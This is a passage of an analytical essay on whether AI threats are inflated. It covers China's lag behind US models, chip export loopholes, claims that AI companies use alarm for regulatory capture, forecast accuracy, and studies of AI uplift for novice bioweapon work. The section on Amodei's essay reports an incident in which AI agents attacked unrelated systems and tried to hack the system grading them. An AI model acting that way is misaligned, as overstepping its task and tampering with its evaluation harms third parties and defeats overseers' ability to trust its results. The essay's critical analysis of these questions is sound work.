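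Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI were less impressed. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. On 41 real flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The assessment was preliminary, covered only hacking and did not estimate the lag in months.

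In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index that gives most weight to coding and agent tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index, using a provisional score. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and added that AI now advances more each month than it used to, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability.

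By late November, people were talking about China losing ground. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Most broad measures from 2026 put China's lag between four and eight months, so a warning that China is close behind is accurate. Claims that it has caught up rest on user votes and on performance in a few kinds of task, mostly coding.

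### Computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis that projects, from the two companies' plans, that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures leave out much of the computing power Chinese developers use. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. US export law does not prevent this because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

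Anthropic thinks that Chinese laboratories stay close mainly through such loopholes and through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, stricter enforcement would lengthen the lag. Scaling01 agrees that distillation helps but suggests that following is also easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. In that case the lag might stay at several months whatever Washington did. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much each factor contributes.

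Computing power matters after training too, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast they work. Benchmarks do not measure this, so they may understate the American advantage in a conflict.

### What is China trying to do?

Chinese policy documents emphasise putting AI to use. The State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in 2025 to spread AI through the government and the economy, and the new Five-Year Plan makes it a priority, according to *Red Lines*, Remler's (2026) report for the think tank CNAS. The plan also lists AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Beijing clearly wants advanced AI, but that doesn't mean it is trying to reach AGI before anyone else.

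Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They add that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. There is also no public sign that the state has pooled the country's scarce chips in one project, which a government in a hurry to build AGI would have good reason to do. Remler counts at least seven leading Chinese developers, and they compete with one another.

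Some of the companies are more ambitious than the government. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that AGI is the company's goal, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Company aims could quickly become state aims because, as Remler points out, no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Communist Party. But American executives also talk about AGI to attract investors and staff, and their statements don't prove that Washington plans to build it.

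Public evidence is limited because Chinese leaders decide such matters in private, and a secret programme would be designed to leave few traces. But analysts who treat the lack of traces as a sign of concealment repeat Team B's reasoning about Soviet submarine detection. The available evidence supports the narrower claim that China wants to use AI throughout its economy, police and armed forces. That could be dangerous even without AGI. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

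### The case that the threat is inflated

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned early on against repeating the error of the Cold War bomber and missile gaps. In October 2026, Vagle argued in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who think a more measured American pace would let China win have misread Beijing's capabilities.

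Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down depends on how long China would need to match today's best American model. The usual lag figure instead measures the age of the American model that China's best model already matches. Scaling01 estimated that, if recent trends continued, Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between late December 2026 and March 2027, or about nine to eleven months after its release. On these figures, a pause of a few months would shorten the American lead without ending it. But a pause would change the trend if it also gave Chinese companies better models to copy or more chips to buy.

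Rendall and his colleagues think some promoters of the race believe what they say, but others may be deliberately inflating the threat, as groups with inside information and a narrow interest have done with foreign dangers before. They add that Washington's loosening of its own chip controls is hard to reconcile with a race for survival. They worry most that talk of a race could start one, because China may feel compelled to compete if it believes the United States is trying to dominate it.

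If they are right, later events will be a poor test of today's warnings. A Chinese crash programme in 2028 would seem to vindicate the people who predicted it, even if their predictions had helped to cause it. A weakness in this argument is that China's 2017 plan for AI leadership came before most of the American campaign, so American rhetoric cannot be the only thing driving Beijing.

### The case that the threat is underrated

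Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are also cheap and widely used at home and abroad, so China gains more from slightly weaker models than America does from better ones. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, but its best example does not depend on trusting the company. Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had early access to it and American companies would have had less time to repair their systems, so a lead of a few months can matter a great deal in hacking.

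Anthropic also argues that a close contest would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. Critics of race framing share this fear but want less racing, whereas Anthropic wants a lead large enough that American developers can be careful without falling behind.

Remler objects to measuring the lag at all. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is a danger whether or not an American model is better at it. Remler argues that policy based on rankings encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. In tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but still completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. It also did not refuse to help, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

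This is the most persuasive argument that the threat is underrated, because it depends on what testers can observe now. Remler accepts, though, that any sufficiently capable model without good safeguards carries some of the same risks, and an American open-weight model would too. The part of the case specific to China is that the Communist Party can direct the companies and use their products for surveillance, censorship and espionage.

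Remler in effect accuses Western researchers of threat deflation, saying that by concentrating on American models they have given Chinese developers "a free pass". The report also describes possible signs of underbalancing, an inadequate response to a real and growing threat. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all late. The United States had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024 and cooperated with allies only occasionally. But a month later the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared within a week of the model's announcement, so the evidence is mixed.

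Chip policy is a harder case. If Anthropic is right about the danger, selling H200s to China while export law leaves overseas data centres open is a clear example of underbalancing. The quarrel between Anthropic and Nvidia over exports would then fit Schweller's explanation that domestic division prevents an adequate response. But officials who want China to depend on American chips are pursuing a strategy, perhaps a mistaken one, rather than simply neglecting a threat.

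### Claims that current tests cannot check

The most alarming argument is that a country that loses the lead in AI may never regain it. In September 2026, the columnist Marc Thiessen reported that Christian Brose, an executive at the weapons maker Anduril, had said a lost lead in self-improving AI cannot be recovered. Anthropic, like Aschenbrenner, expects a lead to grow once AI does much of the research, and adds that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods. But it does not conclude that a lost lead is permanent, and it says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

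Benchmarks measure how good a model is today, but not whether a lead will compound. The record so far gives little support to the idea that America's lead will. American companies have long had more computing power, yet on Epoch's measures China's lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to between four and six months in early 2026. Those who expect the lead to compound can reply that AI has only recently begun to do much AI research, and that chip smuggling and distillation have hidden the effect. Forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on the choice of index. When scaling01 extended current trends, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the index that favours coding and agent tasks, but never to catch up on Epoch's.

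Parts of the argument will become testable. Huawei's output in 2027 will show whether the gap in computing power is widening, and if China's lag lengthens as AI takes over more research, that would be evidence that leads compound. But if Brose is right, that evidence could arrive too late for the country that had fallen behind, so governments have to decide how much to spend in response to the forecast before anyone can check it.

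## Are warnings about the dangers of AI itself inflated?

Threat inflation needs a broader definition to cover warnings about AI itself. Thrall and Cramer had foreign enemies in mind, but here the danger is a technology. Many of the people who warn about AI also develop it for a living, whereas the officers who exaggerated the Soviet bomber fleet had no part in building it.

AI developers have conflicting interests in warning about the dangers of AI. A warning of catastrophe may impress investors or lead to rules that small rivals cannot afford, but it may also scare customers and lead to regulation of the company that issued it. Other companies gain by playing the danger down. Disinterested analysis is scarce because the developers employ many of the best-qualified judges and only they have access to their strongest models before release. The test of who gained is therefore the least informative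 of the four here.

### Warnings as a way to keep out rivals

Since at least 2023, critics have accused AI companies of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

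The accusers could point to a real proposal, Altman's request to the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. A large company can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a start-up can, and the developer of an open-weight model can promise a regulator little about how others will use it. But the accusers also had interests at stake, since Meta gave away its models' weights and Ng invested in AI start-ups.

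David Sacks revived the charge in October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser. He wrote that Anthropic was pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering", and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Sacks had invested in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, Amodei went further than Anthropic had before and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he says, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

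- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic". Karpf believes Amodei means what he says. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf expects the evaluators to be weak. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the state, while Anthropic's evaluators would depend on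 the company for access and might well hope to work there.

These are good reasons to doubt the remedy, but they don't show how large the danger is, because a company can propose a self-serving answer to a real problem. The second step deserves more suspicion than the first, which is Karpf's main target. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they might also protect their lead over everyone else, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Altman and Musk both welcomed the essay, which makes it harder to see the plan as serving Anthropic alone, though they could also have welcomed it because the leading companies are protecting one another.

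The capture theory does not fit the history well, because the AI companies did not invent the fear, though they may still have found uses for it. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper in 2012 on why AIs with very different goals might all seek power and resources, three years before OpenAI was founded and nine before Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite that paper in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, as an example of the view they oppose.

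Many people who share this concern have no company to protect. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but so did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and many academics, including Yoshua Bengio. Professors can gain attention or grants from alarming forecasts, but they don't stand to gain a monopoly.

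The lobbying record also fits poorly with the theory that AI companies stoke fear to obtain licensing. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before a model's release would be disastrous. A company that wanted licensing would have little reason to resist it once legislators took an interest. The charge fits Anthropic better, because it has kept asking for rules.

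Readers can weigh Amodei's evidence apart from his motives. His main evidence is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei has a commercial interest in a competitor's failure, but he cites an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and acknowledges milder incidents at Anthropic.

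His extrapolation is much less well supported. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has a stake in this forecast, though it can be checked against events by September 2027.

The US and Chinese governments both dismissed the alarm, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, and Beijing spoke of fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Neither government wanted to slow AI development, so neither was a disinterested judge. Jacob Coxon, a leading Anthropic researcher, had resigned shortly before and told the BBC that at the current pace there was a strong chance everyone could die in the immediate future. Giving up the job is good evidence that Coxon believed this, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

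### Does alarm advertise the product?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and amplifies inflated claims about a technology. He was criticizing academics and journalists who took companies' boasts at face value but presented them as reasons for alarm. He argued that they worried about powers the technology did not have and neglected the ordinary problems it was already causing.

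Critics of AI have since applied the idea to the companies' own warnings. They argue that these warnings also serve as advertising, because a product that might end civilisation sounds easily capable of ordinary office work. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) makes the related argument that the promise of imminent AGI is central to how companies attract investment. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender traces the marketing back to the 1950s, arguing that the field's founders chose its name partly to appeal to funders. Karpf accepts in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) that AI is real, but he calls the promised AI future "vaporware", a product that companies announce and never deliver. He thinks the industry benefits when people use the word "AI" for both.

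It is hard to measure whether alarm helps companies sell software. But if AI were much weaker than its makers say, their predictions should have failed badly by now. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

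The biggest surprises came in mathematics. Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

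Todd is not neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for company hype. But he also scores his own early forecasts as too low. A survey by Epoch AI found smaller errors among forecasters. Its median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on a hacking benchmark, where models did 20 percentage points better than predicted. On this record, the executives' predictions were only a little too high, and dismissing them as marketing would have been a bad mistake.

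Dismissing AI can be a form of threat deflation. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) complains that the political left has persuaded itself to mock and ignore AI, leaving others to debate what to do about it.

Part of the critics' case survives, because a high score in mathematics does not itself cause harm. Todd himself notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They add that some of the industry's fiercest critics share the executives' belief that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. Vinsel makes a similar complaint.

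Their work also bears on Amodei's claim that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Most tests of that ability use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models.

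But bottlenecks slow some uses of AI more than others. Regulators must approve a new drug before it can help anyone, but a hacker needs no approval, and no institution had to adapt before the swarm in the Hugging Face incident could attack its targets. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to do more to make society resilient. To be convincing, a warning therefore has to include the steps by which a capable model would lead to harm. Researchers have tested those steps most directly for biological weapons.

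### Can AI help a novice make a bioweapon?

These studies measure uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search. The first results were reassuring. In a 2024 RAND experiment, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the plans were about equally workable. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the models RAND used dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's 2024 trial with 100 participants found small gains that were not statistically significant.

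By 2025 the companies had become more cautious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter safeguards, partly because novices in its small trials had made noticeably better plans with the model's help. OpenAI took a similar step in July with its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model could take a novice all the way to a weapon, and OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its model could do so.

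Larger trials followed in 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices working at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026), while Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Gupta's team, most of them at Amazon, had non-experts write attack plans. The AI company Reflection ran a small planning exercise before releasing its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

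| Study | Design | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plans, with or without AI | 15 teams | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer, with or without AI | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks, with or without AI | 153 novices | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
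| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans, with or without AI | 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology | No material uplift in biology |
| Reflection | Written plans, using Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3 | A small group | Not statistically significant |

The most impressive number in the table comes from Zhang's study, but a commentary on the study, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that novices got only about 5% of answers right without AI and about 17% with it, so most of their answers were still wrong. Yet on three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI did better than the experts. Nearly 90% of participants also said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

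Before the laboratory trial, a group of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. Forecasters who had underestimated AI in mathematics thus overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

That doesn't prove the models were useless, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The novices with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the intermediate steps. Hong's team pooled the data and reached a best estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes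 that a large effect is unlikely and a modest one possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

Amazon's finding depends partly on a demanding rule. Its researchers counted uplift only if AI improved both plans people wrote from scratch and plans they had already drafted, each by at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The model reached that threshold for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards and retested it before wider release. Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer a low result, but the experts who graded the plans didn't know which ones had involved AI.

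Results from written tests and laboratory work can differ for several reasons. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts write such questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many people also used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and in Zhang's study the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them.

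Laboratory work also comes in stages, and failing one can undo success at the others. Suppose 5% of novices finish without help, and AI makes them 1.25 times as likely to pass one stage. If nothing else changes, about 6% will finish, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77. A written test would detect the improvement at that stage, but a trial of this size could easily miss it.

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later found that the models' mistakes had been part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined one task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting a key choice right. Only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. But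 the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been the more able novices, so 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with a workable approach. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection. Novices may also be the wrong group to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder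 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases show that trained people use AI for sensitive work, but not how much it helped them.

On this evidence, anyone who said in 2025 that chatbots could turn novices into bioweapon makers was inflating the threat. The companies claimed only that they could no longer rule out their models giving serious help. That was reasonable, and it has become more so as the models have improved. Laboratory results will keep lagging behind the models. The novices in Hong's study finished in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models in November 2026.
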